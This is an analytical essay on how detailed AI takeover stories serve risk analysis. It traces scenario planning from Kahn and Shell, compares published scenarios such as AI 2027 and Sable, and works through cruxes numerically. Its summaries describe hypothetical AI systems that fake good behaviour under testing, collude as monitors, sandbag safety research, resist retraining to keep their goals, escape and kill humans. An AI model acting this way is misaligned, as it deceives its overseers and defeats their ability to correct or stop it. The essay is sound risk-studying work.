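# What Detailed Stories of AI Takeover Contribute to Risk Analysis

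## What a takeover scenario is and what it can be used for

An AI takeover scenario is a concrete, step-by-step story of one way AI could take control of the future from humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described one in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and researchers have published many more since 2019. Among the best known are AI 2027, a month-by-month account published online in April 2025, and the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. These scenarios are meant to contribute to the study of risk, which raises the question of what a story can add that an argument or a numerical estimate cannot.

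Take the claim that a misaligned AI could seize power. A writer who turned it into a story might end up with something like this:

1. A company trains an AI system to do software research and rewards it for high test scores. The system learns to pursue high scores, and the computing power that produces them, rather than the company's interests.
2. The system recognises when testers are watching and behaves well. The company, three months ahead of a rival, puts a hundred thousand copies to work.
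3. The copies write most of the code for their successor and train it to pursue their own goal. The company relies on other copies of the same system to monitor the work, and those copies report nothing.
4. The government, afraid of falling behind another country, lets the successor run power stations, factories and weapons production.
5. Once the machines can maintain themselves without human staff, the successor stops obeying instructions. Nobody has the means to switch it off.

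The original claim commits the person making it to very little. The writer of the story had to decide where the bad goal came from, why the tests missed it, why the company went ahead anyway, how software got control of physical machinery, and when it became too late to object. Critics can challenge each of these decisions, though a strict reader would also want dates, which the story lacks.

### The basic terms

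An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. Nobody has to die, and the systems need not use force, since people could hand over the decisions one at a time. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. It can be quite harmless, as when a chatbot flatters its users.

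Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. The five-step story does not strictly require superintelligence, because its AI systems win through their numbers and position. The writer does have to decide how long takeoff lasts, because a takeoff of ten years requires an explanation of why companies and governments carried on through a decade of warnings, while one of weeks hardly requires any explanation of why nobody stepped in.

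A load-bearing assumption is a step without which a story's ending would not follow. The monitoring in step 3 is one, because the company might find out in time if it had an independent monitor that reported what it saw. The three-month lead is not, because the story would end the same way with a five-month lead. Planners used the phrase before AI researchers did. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, a handbook from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with roots in military planning, makes the search for "load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions" one of five steps in checking a plan. According to RAND's 2002 summary of the book, unwelcome surprises often come from an assumption that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making.

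A crux is a claim that two sides disagree about, where settling it would bring their conclusions much closer. A load-bearing assumption may not be a crux, because both sides may accept it. For example, an optimist and a pessimist might both expect the government to hand over the power stations at step 4. The story depends heavily on that step, but their disagreement may be entirely about whether testers would catch the system at step 2.

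### Stories, forecasts, arguments and fiction

Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, concluded that planners agree on what a scenario is more than they admit, although futurists have complained for decades that nobody can define the term. They searched the literature on scenario planning for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", found 405 passages, and counted how often words appeared in the 77 that contained a usable definition. In their composite definition, a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future, shaped by outside forces, that belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives. Takeover stories fit this definition except that many stand alone, or nearly so, and a reader who sees only one future can easily take it for a prediction.

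A forecast states how probable an event is, and anyone can score it once the outcome is known. It may be only a number, whereas a scenario describes one path events could take and may give no probability. The UN climate panel's 2014 glossary, quoted by the energy modellers of the Openmod Initiative, says scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". In AI, the simplest forecast is "p(doom)", a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine those odds. People also mean different things by doom, some human extinction and others the collapse of civilisation. So two people who both answer "10 per cent" may be forecasting different events for different reasons.

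One might argue that systems trained on imperfect rewards tend to acquire unintended goals, that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, and that capable systems will therefore tend to seek power. To refute this argument, an opponent has to find a false premise or a bad inference. Showing that one event in a takeover story would go differently isn't enough, because the story describes only one of the many paths the argument covers. But if a writer can find no believable sequence of events that fits the argument, that can be a reason to doubt it.

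A threat model is a structured account of how a harm could arise, listing causes, necessary conditions and points of intervention. It is meant to cover the ways things can go wrong, whereas a story follows one of them to the end.

Novelists and screenwriters also tell stories of AI taking over, without any commitment to plausibility. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) lists some of the pressures that make their stories less plausible. They have to entertain, which favours extremes. They need something to show on a screen, which favours robots. And hardly anyone holds them to account for misleading the public about the future. People who write takeover scenarios do accept a duty not to mislead the public, but they also want readers, so they may still be drawn to extremes.

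### Where the method came from

Herman Kahn, a defence strategist at RAND, began writing scenarios in the 1950s to work out how a nuclear war with the Soviet Union might come about. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces the idea to Kahn's doubts about computer calculation. Kahn separated "statistical uncertainty", the random variation that mathematics handles well, from "real uncertainty", which arises from people's differing assumptions and objectives and which calculation can't remove. His scenarios were for real uncertainty. They had to show how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. The humorist Leo Rosten reportedly suggested the name, an old Hollywood term for a screenplay. According to Spaniol and Rowland, Kahn liked its emphasis on creating a story rather than a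 forecast.

Pierre Wack made the method famous at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the early 1970s. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually right but fail when conditions change, which is when a company most needs them. His team's 1972 scenarios included a disruption of the oil supply in 1975, and the real one came in the autumn of 1973. But Harvard Business Review (2013) maintains that scenario planning at Shell was never really about prediction, and Fosbrook finds the link between the scenarios and the company's success questionable. Wack also changed what "scenario" meant. Kahn's scenarios described how events unfold, but at Shell, according to Millett (2009) in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, a scenario came to mean an end state, regardless of how the world reached it. Stories of AI takeover return to Kahn's approach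 of describing the path.

### Four jobs for a story

People use takeover stories to show that an outcome is possible, to estimate its probability, to find where they disagree, and to test a plan. Each purpose has its own standard of success, and some of the dispute over these stories probably comes from readers who judge a story by a purpose its author didn't intend.

A single path is enough to show that an outcome is possible, however improbable the path, as long as it contains no impossible step. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), by the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer, describes how his team tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to write such a scenario, asking only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-odd nuclear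 warheads, some people would probably survive. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone, provided the AI also found a way to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of certain industrial greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team started out sceptical but concluded that extinction was possible, though immensely hard to bring about. They did not estimate its probability, which they didn't need to do to show that it was possible.

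They also listed four things an AI would have to do to wipe out humanity: acquire that objective, gain control of key physical systems, get help from humans while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human support. The list is already a small threat model, since blocking any one of the four would stop the attempt. But the requirements depend heavily on the ending a writer chooses, and a takeover requires control, not extinction. In the comments on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that an AI with control could kill everyone later and would have billions of years to do it. Because Vermeer's work is about extinction, it doesn't show that a takeover would be hard.

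It is much harder to use a story to estimate probability. The chance of a takeover is the sum of the chances of all the separate paths to it, so even a perfect figure for one path gives only a minimum. Every detail the writer adds makes that path less likely, though readers may feel it becomes more likely, an error related to the conjunction fallacy. Neither Kahn nor Wack put probabilities on scenarios. Millett collects three reasons from their successors for leaving them out: numbers look more precise than anyone's knowledge allows, the least likely scenario sometimes deserves the most attention, and teams can agree on which scenarios are plausible but rarely on which are probable.

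Millett, who has worked on more than a hundred projects, argues instead for giving scenarios probabilities. Without numbers, he says, executives drift towards whichever scenario they find most interesting, and nobody has to explain a judgment. At Battelle, the research institute where he worked, experts picked up to 24 relevant factors, gave each one two to four possible outcomes with starting probabilities, and estimated how each outcome would raise or lower the chances of the others. A program then worked out which combinations came up most often. This method lets other people see and criticise the experts' judgments. But Millett does not say how often the top-ranked scenario came true, and forecasts need to be checked against that kind of record. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10 per cent chance, about ten should happen.

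A story can help people find their disagreements even if it is unlikely or unbelievable, as long as readers who reject the ending can name the step they reject and settling the question at that step would change their minds. Wack's team at Shell did something similar with a scenario they did not believe. Many Shell managers assumed that oil supply would keep growing with demand, so the planners wrote out what would have to happen for the managers to be right, and called it the "three-miracles" scenario. Drillers would have to find enough oil in every producing region at once, when Shell's own staff put the chance at 30 per cent for each region alone. The producing countries would have to drain their reserves to suit their customers and leave the money in the bank to lose value. With no spare capacity, there could also be no war in the region, no natural disaster and no unexpected surge in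 demand. Managers who had never examined their comfortable assumption could now see what it required them to believe.

Using a story to test a plan succeeds if planners learn where the plan fails and act on it. Suppose a company intends to shut its AI down at the first open disobedience. That plan is useless in the five-step story, because the system obeys until it no longer depends on anyone. The company can learn this without deciding whether the story has a 1 per cent or a 40 per cent chance of coming true, though the probability would affect how much to spend on a remedy. Shell's planners also checked for the opposite mistake, preparing too early. They wrote "phantom" scenarios in which the oil crisis came five or fifteen years late, and used them to measure how much the company would regret its early preparations.

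At first, though, the 1972 scenarios did rather badly as a test of plans. They got top management's attention, the second tier of managers clearly enjoyed the unusually long presentations, and Wack believed he had won over much of the audience. But over the following months he found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard.

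## The main published stories and how they differ

Shell's planners wrote for the managers of one company, but AI takeover stories are public, mostly on blogs and forums. They differ considerably in how AI systems gain power. In some, people gradually hand it over, while in others the systems hide their goals until they are strong enough to take it. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, published one story of each kind in 2019, as the two parts of his essay *What failure looks like*. Both are short and have almost no characters.

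### Power that people give away

The first part of the essay is about the difference between what people want and what they can measure. A city that wants less crime measures reported crime, and a government that wants its citizens to live well has to rely on how satisfied they say they are. Companies and governments train AI systems to improve these figures, and because the systems do it well, they are given more of the work in policing, logistics and management. For a while, improving the figures also improves what they are meant to measure. As the systems become more capable, though, they find easier ways to improve the figures alone. Reported crime, for example, can fall because people have stopped reporting it. Some people see where this is leading, but hardly anyone gives up their systems, because a company or country that does so falls behind those that keep theirs. Humans don't lose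 control on any particular day. They may even survive, in a world where machines pursue the wrong measures much as some large corporations do today.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, told a harsher version in 2021. Software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that let it do so beat companies that don't. The automated companies find it quicker to deal with one another than with firms that people run. In time they can supply each other with all the materials, buildings, power and machines they need, forming what Critch calls the production web. Its systems aim at output, a much cruder target than a city's crime figures. People have years of warning, but shareholders profit and regulators go along with the companies. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are too well defended and too closely tied to people's daily needs to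 close. The web goes on to use up farmland, drinking water and finally the oxygen in the air, which humans need and the machines don't, and humans die out even though no system set out to kill anyone.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control even if AI systems have no badly chosen target and do more or less what their owners ask. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because none of them could run without people. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI does the work, a government can fund itself by taxing AI companies and has less reason to keep its citizens content. Citizens with less money and less political influence can't easily push for laws that would restore their place in the economy, and if AI also produces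 most of what they read and watch, they may not want to. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. In the end, people cannot influence the decisions that govern their lives and may not be able to get enough resources to live on.

*Gradual Disempowerment* stretches the definition of a takeover, because every individual AI system may be obedient. If the undesirable goals belong to anything, they belong to the companies and states that the systems make up. The paper is also more of an argument than a story. It has no dates, no named companies and no single event that a critic could call impossible.

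### Power that systems take

In the second part of Christiano's essay, training produces systems that seek influence for its own sake. Developers keep whichever systems score well, and an influence-seeking system scores well because it obeys to avoid being shut down. Such systems behave impeccably while people give them more and more of the economy to run. Then a shock, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack, causes a few automated systems to fail. The disturbance pushes others into conditions that their training never covered, and the failures spread. Afterwards, people face many capable, influence-seeking systems that they can no longer get rid of. This scenario requires the systems to be widely used when the shock arrives, but it doesn't require them to be exceptionally intelligent or to have planned anything together.

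*It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World* (2022), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, describes a much faster takeover. A researcher at a fictional technology company starts an automated search for better learning methods and leaves it running. One of the resulting models reads old warnings about an AI that turns on its makers in order to manufacture paperclips. It models that character so well that it considers whether it might be the character, and how much reward it could collect by acting the part. It gets out onto the internet, copies itself to computers around the world, and keeps the people who might respond so busy with one emergency after another that they never catch up. The piece is full of jokes and reads as fiction, but Gwern linked many of its steps to published machine-learning research, so a sceptical reader can at least look up that research.

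*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, by Joshua Clymer, who works on technical safety at Redwood Research, came out in early 2025. An AI voice reads it aloud in *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In the story, an AI company's best system takes over more and more of the company's research and learns to look well behaved while pursuing its own goals. As the staff come to depend on it, it gains control of the company's computers and plants copies of itself beyond the company's reach. It then releases engineered diseases that bring down human civilisation, and a small number of people survive on its terms.

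In the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares follow an AI called Sable. Galvanic, the fictional company that built it, runs it on an enormous number of chips for one long night to work on famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Sable reasons in a form that nobody at Galvanic can read. During the night it realises that Galvanic will retrain it and that this could change what it wants, so it works out how to keep its goals. Galvanic then rents it out to customers. Copies in different places act together, and some escape, get money and recruit people who don't know who they are working for.

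Sable holds off on building something smarter than itself because, like its makers, it can't be sure that a successor would share its goals. Meanwhile it needs people to run the power stations and make the chips. So it releases an engineered disease that kills many and leaves many more in need of treatment, and the survivors turn to AI for cures and for workers to replace the dead. Robots gradually take over the jobs. Once Sable learns how to make itself smarter without losing its goals, it no longer needs humans, and it consumes the planet. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about the ending, but they offer this path as one example and do not expect events to follow it.

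### AI 2027 and its two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a date for almost every event in its story. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and builds AI mainly to speed up AI research. Early in 2026 its systems let it improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster than it could without them. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal its latest model. By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

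Agent-4 does not share OpenBrain's goals. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and OpenBrain could check its honesty in only a few areas, so it has come to like succeeding and to regard the rules as a nuisance. It behaves well because good behaviour will let it design its own successor. Then an older model that monitors Agent-4 notices that copies of it get better at some kinds of safety research when OpenBrain adds random noise to them, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do that research badly. Other tools pick up signs that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. None of this is proof, and the leading Chinese company is only two months behind. After a whistleblower goes to the press, a committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story then follows each choice separately.

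In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to carry on. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to be loyal to Agent-4, and Agent-5 is superb at office politics and lobbying. December 2027 is probably the last month when humans have any chance of stopping it. In 2028, Agent-5 makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, whose goals also differ from its makers', and each AI persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI directs the factories, which are producing a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029, the two governments make peace and agree to replace both AIs with a single one that is supposed to look after everybody, but the two AIs design it to serve them instead. People live in great comfort until the middle of 2030, when the new AI kills nearly all of them with biological weapons to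 take their land.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) summarizes the slowdown ending of the group's earlier story, in which OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. OpenBrain's researchers go back to weaker systems whose reasoning they can read, then build up to a superintelligence that does as they ask. America and China still reach a deal. Humans stay in control, though a small committee holds most of the power.

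Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story forwards from the present day. They asked what would happen next, wrote the period up to mid-2025, and repeated the process until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people role-play governments, companies or AI systems in an unfolding crisis. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text in a livelier style.

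AI 2027 has two endings, a race and a slowdown. Its authors say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending, and their questions led them to the race. They then wrote the slowdown to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They went back to the committee's decision and described what they thought was most likely to leave humans in control, much as Shell's planners had worked back from an ending in their "three-miracles" scenario. Because the two endings were written in different ways, they shouldn't be read as equally likely. The slowdown isn't a recommendation either, since the authors say they don't endorse many of the choices in either branch.

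The title "AI 2027" can mislead readers about when Kokotajlo and colleagues expected human-level AI. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. They also consider the story up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than what follows, because until then they could mostly extend existing trends. During 2027, AI in the story goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything, and they thought this progress might plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

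### Christiano's scenario of November 2026

Christiano returned to the subject seven years after *What failure looks like*. In the meantime he had run AI safety at a US government institute, and in September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. That November he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he said that people who follow AI closely had seen "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad", as Gibbs (2026) reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. A week later he set out a concrete scenario on a podcast. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was speaking as a private citizen.

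The story begins with companies automating AI research. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, explained that when AI does all of the research, any improvement in training methods gives a company more and better AI researchers, who can then find further improvements. He thought full automation could easily be several months or several years away. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises what might follow. A swarm of AI agents inside a company gains effective control of it and escapes. Billions of copies take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and then overthrow the American government. All of this could plausibly happen within six to twelve months.

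Häggström calls the first stage a larger version of the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien 2026) recounts this and other cases from that summer in which agents got loose. Gwern had to imagine an AI getting out of the company that trained it, whereas Christiano could point to a small example. Still, breaking into another company is much less than taking control of the AI's own developer, let alone a country.

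A takeover story also has to explain why the company doesn't stop. Christiano's explanation is close to the one in *AI 2027*. He told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, that AI companies' security is too weak, so if one of them built a very powerful system and held it back for safety, somebody might well steal the system or the methods behind it. He also put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if developers do not slow down. Those forecasts are about takeover and superintelligence in general, not this particular sequence of events.

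Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. The 2026 scenario differs more from the 2019 essay. In both parts of that essay, AI systems spread through the whole economy before humans lose control, whereas in the 2026 scenario the decisive events could take place inside one company while most of the economy still looks familiar. Other researchers now tell similar stories, including one by Ajeya Cotra that Steckler (2026) quotes in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*. In Cotra's story, a swarm of agents first comes to run an AI company and then exploits the dependence of governments and armies on its systems. Steckler, however, doubts that AI could seize power by military force.

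### Speed, number and type of misalignment

In 2021, Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven takeover scenarios and found that three variables were enough to tell them apart. The first is speed, meaning whether AI ability jumps suddenly, much faster than past progress would suggest. The second is whether a single system takes over or many do. The third is the type of misalignment. In outer misalignment, developers train a system towards the wrong objective and it pursues that objective, like the system that drives down reported crime. In inner misalignment, training gives the system some other goal, like the influence-seekers in the second part of Christiano's essay.

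Clarke and Martin classified the stories from 2019 and 2021. The table extends their scheme to the later stories, though some don't fit it neatly. It also lists the step each writer describes in most detail and the step each covers most briefly.

| Story | Speed | One system or many | Misalignment | Told in most detail | Passed over fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 (2019) | Slow | Many | Outer | How measures part ways with what people want | When it becomes too late |
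| *What failure looks like*, part 2 (2019) | Slow | Many | Inner | Why good behaviour proves little | How the systems hold off humans after the shock |
| Production web (2021) | Slow | Many | Outer | How automated companies beat the rest | Why governments do nothing for years |
| *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World* (2022) | Fast | One, in many copies | Hard to place, since it pursues reward itself | The training run and the model's change of course | How disorder turns into defeat |
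| *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) | Slow | Many | Neither needed | How institutions stop depending on people | Dates and particular decisions |
| *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) | Fast | One, in many copies | Inner | How the system gets control of its company | Where its goals come from |
| *AI 2027*, race ending (2025) | Fast | One, then two that join forces | Some of both | AI research inside OpenBrain | The peace deal between America and China |
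| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending (2025) | Fast, after a pause | One, which obeys | Some of both, caught in time | How OpenBrain finds Agent-4 out | How its replacements turn out loyal |
| Sable, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Fast | One, in many copies | Inner | The night of mathematics and the escape | The final growth into superintelligence |
| Christiano's scenario (November 2026) | Fast | A swarm from one company | Either would do | How automated research feeds on itself | The overthrow of the government, a few words in Häggström's summary |

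All the slow stories in the table involve many systems, and in nearly all the fast ones a single system or swarm takes control. Other combinations are possible. Critch wrote a fast story with many systems, the "flash economy", in which several AIs become superintelligent within months and divide the Earth among themselves to avoid fighting. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a slower one in which a single AI keeps buying more computing power and using it to improve itself until it can defeat everybody else. Clarke and Martin covered both stories, noted that highly capable, general-purpose agents take over in all seven of their scenarios, and asked for more stories about AI with narrower abilities.

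The number of systems is hard to count. OpenBrain's 300,000 copies of Agent-4 count as one system only because they have the same goal. Whether one company can dominate depends on how close its rivals are. By early 2026 several companies seemed to be competing for the lead, so the AI Futures Project wrote a variant of its story in which OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, each only a month behind.

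The type of misalignment affects how much warning people get. Clarke and Martin treat outer misalignment as a matter of degree, and compare the training objective to a window through which the system sees the world. If the window is large and clear, a system can't make the view look good without making the world fairly good too. This roughly describes the first part of Christiano's 2019 essay, and Clarke and Martin give perhaps even odds that the AI systems there leave some humans alone. Christiano's 2021 story has a smaller window. In it, an AI-run factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist, and people respond by adding sensors and penalties. These fixes hold until the systems find it easier to seize the sensors than to improve what the sensors show. The production web has the smallest window, because its systems see only output. Smaller windows should produce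 more accidents early on, so a writer who chooses a crude objective has to assume stronger commercial pressure to explain why people didn't stop after the accidents.

Fast and slow stories involve a similar trade-off. A fast story needs an AI that can go from almost nothing to control of the world, while a slow story needs people who carry on despite the warnings, but its AI systems may need hardly any special ability. Clarke and Martin estimate that takeover in the first part of *What failure looks like* requires effectively no capability, because people keep handing over power without a fight. Slow stories will be harder to believe for readers who think governments would react sensibly to a few disasters, and fast ones for readers who doubt that intelligence translates quickly into physical power.

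### What the writers pass over

The gaps in the table mostly follow from these choices. Christiano, Critch and Kulveit explain incentives at length and hardly ever describe a particular decision, so a critic can dispute the incentives but has no meeting or vote to examine. *AI 2027* describes many meetings and votes. It covers events inside OpenBrain in great detail, which isn't surprising given that Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. But when America and China negotiate an end to their arms race two years later in the story, the only description of the negotiation is "after much AI-assisted debate".

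Kokotajlo and colleagues are less sure of the later events because, from October 2027, they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields. They compare this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They continued anyway because the story would have lost much of its value if it had stopped at saying that the AI somehow finds a way to win. Yudkowsky and Soares have the same difficulty with Sable, and write least about the stage at which it is far cleverer than they are.

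Some of the quick steps are crucial to the plots. Sable and Agent-4 must each create a more capable AI that shares its goals, a problem their own makers failed to solve. Sable waits until it knows how, and much of the story's plot depends on that delay. Agent-4 succeeds by about November 2027, only weeks after the committee's vote. Kokotajlo and colleagues make this easier to believe by giving it 300,000 copies that think 60 times as fast as humans, and by having it postpone the hardest part, which is settling what it ultimately values. It builds Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 and leaves the details for later. If that had failed, Agent-5 would have had goals of its own, and the race ending would have needed a different plot.

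AI 2027 also depends on a technical detail that is easy to miss. Agent-3, the model before Agent-4, stops reasoning in written English and starts passing itself long strings of numbers that humans can't easily interpret. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this "neuralese" and say that, to their knowledge, no leading company had used it in its best models when they wrote. They add that if the first AIs to automate AI research still think in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice, and the story would be different in important ways and more optimistic. Sable's reasoning is unreadable too. Kokotajlo and colleagues took care not to make their plot depend on superhuman persuasion. Agent-5 is far better at lobbying than any human, but they say the plot would still work if it were only as good as a typical corporate lobbyist.

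### How much of the risk the stories cover

Clarke and Martin estimated their coverage from a 2021 survey of researchers in AI safety and governance by Alexis Carlier, Clarke and Jonas Schuett. Respondents supposed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided 100 per cent among the ways it might have happened. On average they gave 16 per cent to a single superintelligence taking over, 18 per cent to the first part of *What failure looks like* and 16 per cent to the second, about half in total. They gave another 26 per cent to war and to people misusing AI, neither of which is a takeover by AI, and 25 per cent to "other".

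Several respondents who chose "other" described clear variations on one of the three stories. Clarke and Martin had also covered variations, so they estimated their own coverage at between 50 and 75 per cent, probably nearer to 50. Even if every "other" answer had been a variation, the total could hardly have exceeded 75 per cent, because war and misuse account for the rest.

These percentages don't measure how likely a catastrophe is, because respondents had to assume one. They also depend on the list of options, and most of the stories in the table did not yet exist when the researchers answered. A respondent who feared the scenario Kulveit and colleagues later described would probably have had to choose between the first part of Christiano's essay and "other".

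## Whether stories reveal what people disagree about

Most people who argue over takeover stories disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely, which Carlier's survey did not cover. A common defence of the stories is that they help each side find out why the other disagrees. To judge that defence, it helps to know exactly when settling a claim would make two people disagree less.

### When a claim is a crux

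Anna and Ben are invented, and so are their numbers. They are arguing about claim C, that the first AI systems able to automate AI research will have goals their developers did not intend. Both think a takeover has a probability of 0.30 if C is true and 0.02 if it is false. Anna gives C a probability of 0.6, while Ben gives it 0.1. To reach a total, each of them weights the two conditional probabilities by the chances that C is true and that it is false:

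- Anna: (0.6 × 0.30) + (0.4 × 0.02) = 0.188
- Ben: (0.1 × 0.30) + (0.9 × 0.02) = 0.048

Their estimates differ by 0.14. If researchers show that C is true, both estimates move to 0.30, and if they show that it is false, both move to 0.02. The gap closes either way, so C is a perfect crux.

Now suppose Anna sees many other routes to a takeover, so C makes little difference to her estimate. She puts the probability of a takeover at 0.20 if C is true and 0.17 if it is false. Her total is still 0.188, and she and Ben still disagree about C as much as before. But learning whether C is true no longer brings their estimates together. If it is true, Anna moves to 0.20 and Ben to 0.30, so Ben becomes the more worried. If it is false, Anna moves to 0.17 and Ben to 0.02, which leaves them slightly further apart than when they started.

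C is a good crux only if two people give it different probabilities and broadly agree on what would follow from it. The second condition is easy to miss, so Anna and Ben could argue about C for years without discovering that their real disagreement is about the other routes. One way to measure a crux is to compare the current gap between their estimates with the average gap they should expect once they know whether C is true. In the first case that average is zero. In the second it is 0.12 using Anna's probability for C and 0.145 using Ben's, so Ben should expect settling C to leave them no closer.

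### The case for stories, and the reply

A reader who doubts a story that includes a theft, a vote and a factory can be asked which of these would not happen. If they had heard only that capable AI systems will tend to seek power, they might have called it far-fetched and ended the conversation there. Steckler's doubt about military force, for example, is an objection to one stage near the end. Critics also find it easier to correct someone else's account than to produce their own. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to the joke that the best way to get the right answer on the internet is to post a wrong one. It suggests borrowing the structure of someone else's model and putting in your own probabilities.

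Stories can also resolve disagreements about words. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Two people could easily mistake such a difference for a disagreement about the technology. If a writer describes what the machines do and who still has a job, readers don't have to agree on what to call it. But this doesn't resolve every disagreement. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

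The main objection to using stories this way is that they don't identify which steps the ending depends on. *AI 2027* contains hundreds of details, most of which could change without affecting the ending, and the easiest details to attack are often among these. A story also usually leaves out what would happen if one of its steps didn't occur, and Anna and Ben differed in their estimates of this in the second case.

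*AI 2027* reveals points of disagreement better than most stories. Its two endings diverge at the committee's vote, so readers can see that Kokotajlo and colleagues think the outcome depends on that vote, and what they think would follow from each result. A reader who thinks Agent-4's replacements would also have been disloyal can see that they disagree with the writers about the replacements rather than the vote.

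### What happened when people argued over AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues asked readers to debate their scenario and offered prizes for the best alternatives. In 2025 a sceptic who uses language models for programming answered on LessWrong with a list of predictions for the end of 2027. The predictions describe a counter-scenario in which little happens, language models stop improving, and people discuss what should replace them.

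The sceptic did name a step that would fail, and gave a reason. The sceptic argued that a language model passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each word (96 in GPT-3), then starts again with little more than the words so far. On this view, it can't explore many lines of thought, drop the bad ones and connect the good ones, as people do when they have an original idea, so it would never take over AI research. Other participants then argued about this limit. One pointed out that a human neuron takes about a millisecond to affect its neighbours and that people react in about 200 milliseconds, so a human reaction can't involve more than about 200 steps in a row either. Another answered that models can get round the limit by reasoning in writing. Defenders of stories hope for this sort of exchange. The question has also turned out to be testable against events, and the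 plateau had not come by December 2026.

Much of the rest of the post was about the dates and the modelling behind them, where the story was less helpful. Its authors' median dates were also later than 2027. One of them had considered the story's pace faster than about 80 per cent of the outcomes they thought likely, and agreed with most of the sceptic's predictions as a median case. The sceptic expected AI to become a major problem eventually, and wrote that being wrong about the timing would matter about as much as learning that a gunman will shoot you in fifteen minutes rather than five.

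The sceptic attacked the year in the title of "AI 2027" at length and with care, but the date was a poor crux for the question of takeover. The two sides gave very different probabilities to superhuman AI by the end of 2027, and settling that disagreement would have barely changed their views on whether AI is dangerous. The sceptic could have learned this from a much shorter document or by asking the other side.

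Another participant had tried to write a rival account in which AI develops like an ordinary technology, but had struggled to find concrete near-term differences from *AI 2027*. If two people expect similar events for the next few years and opposite endings, comparing their stories will show them where they disagree, but they may have to wait a long time to learn who was right.

### Would people push back?

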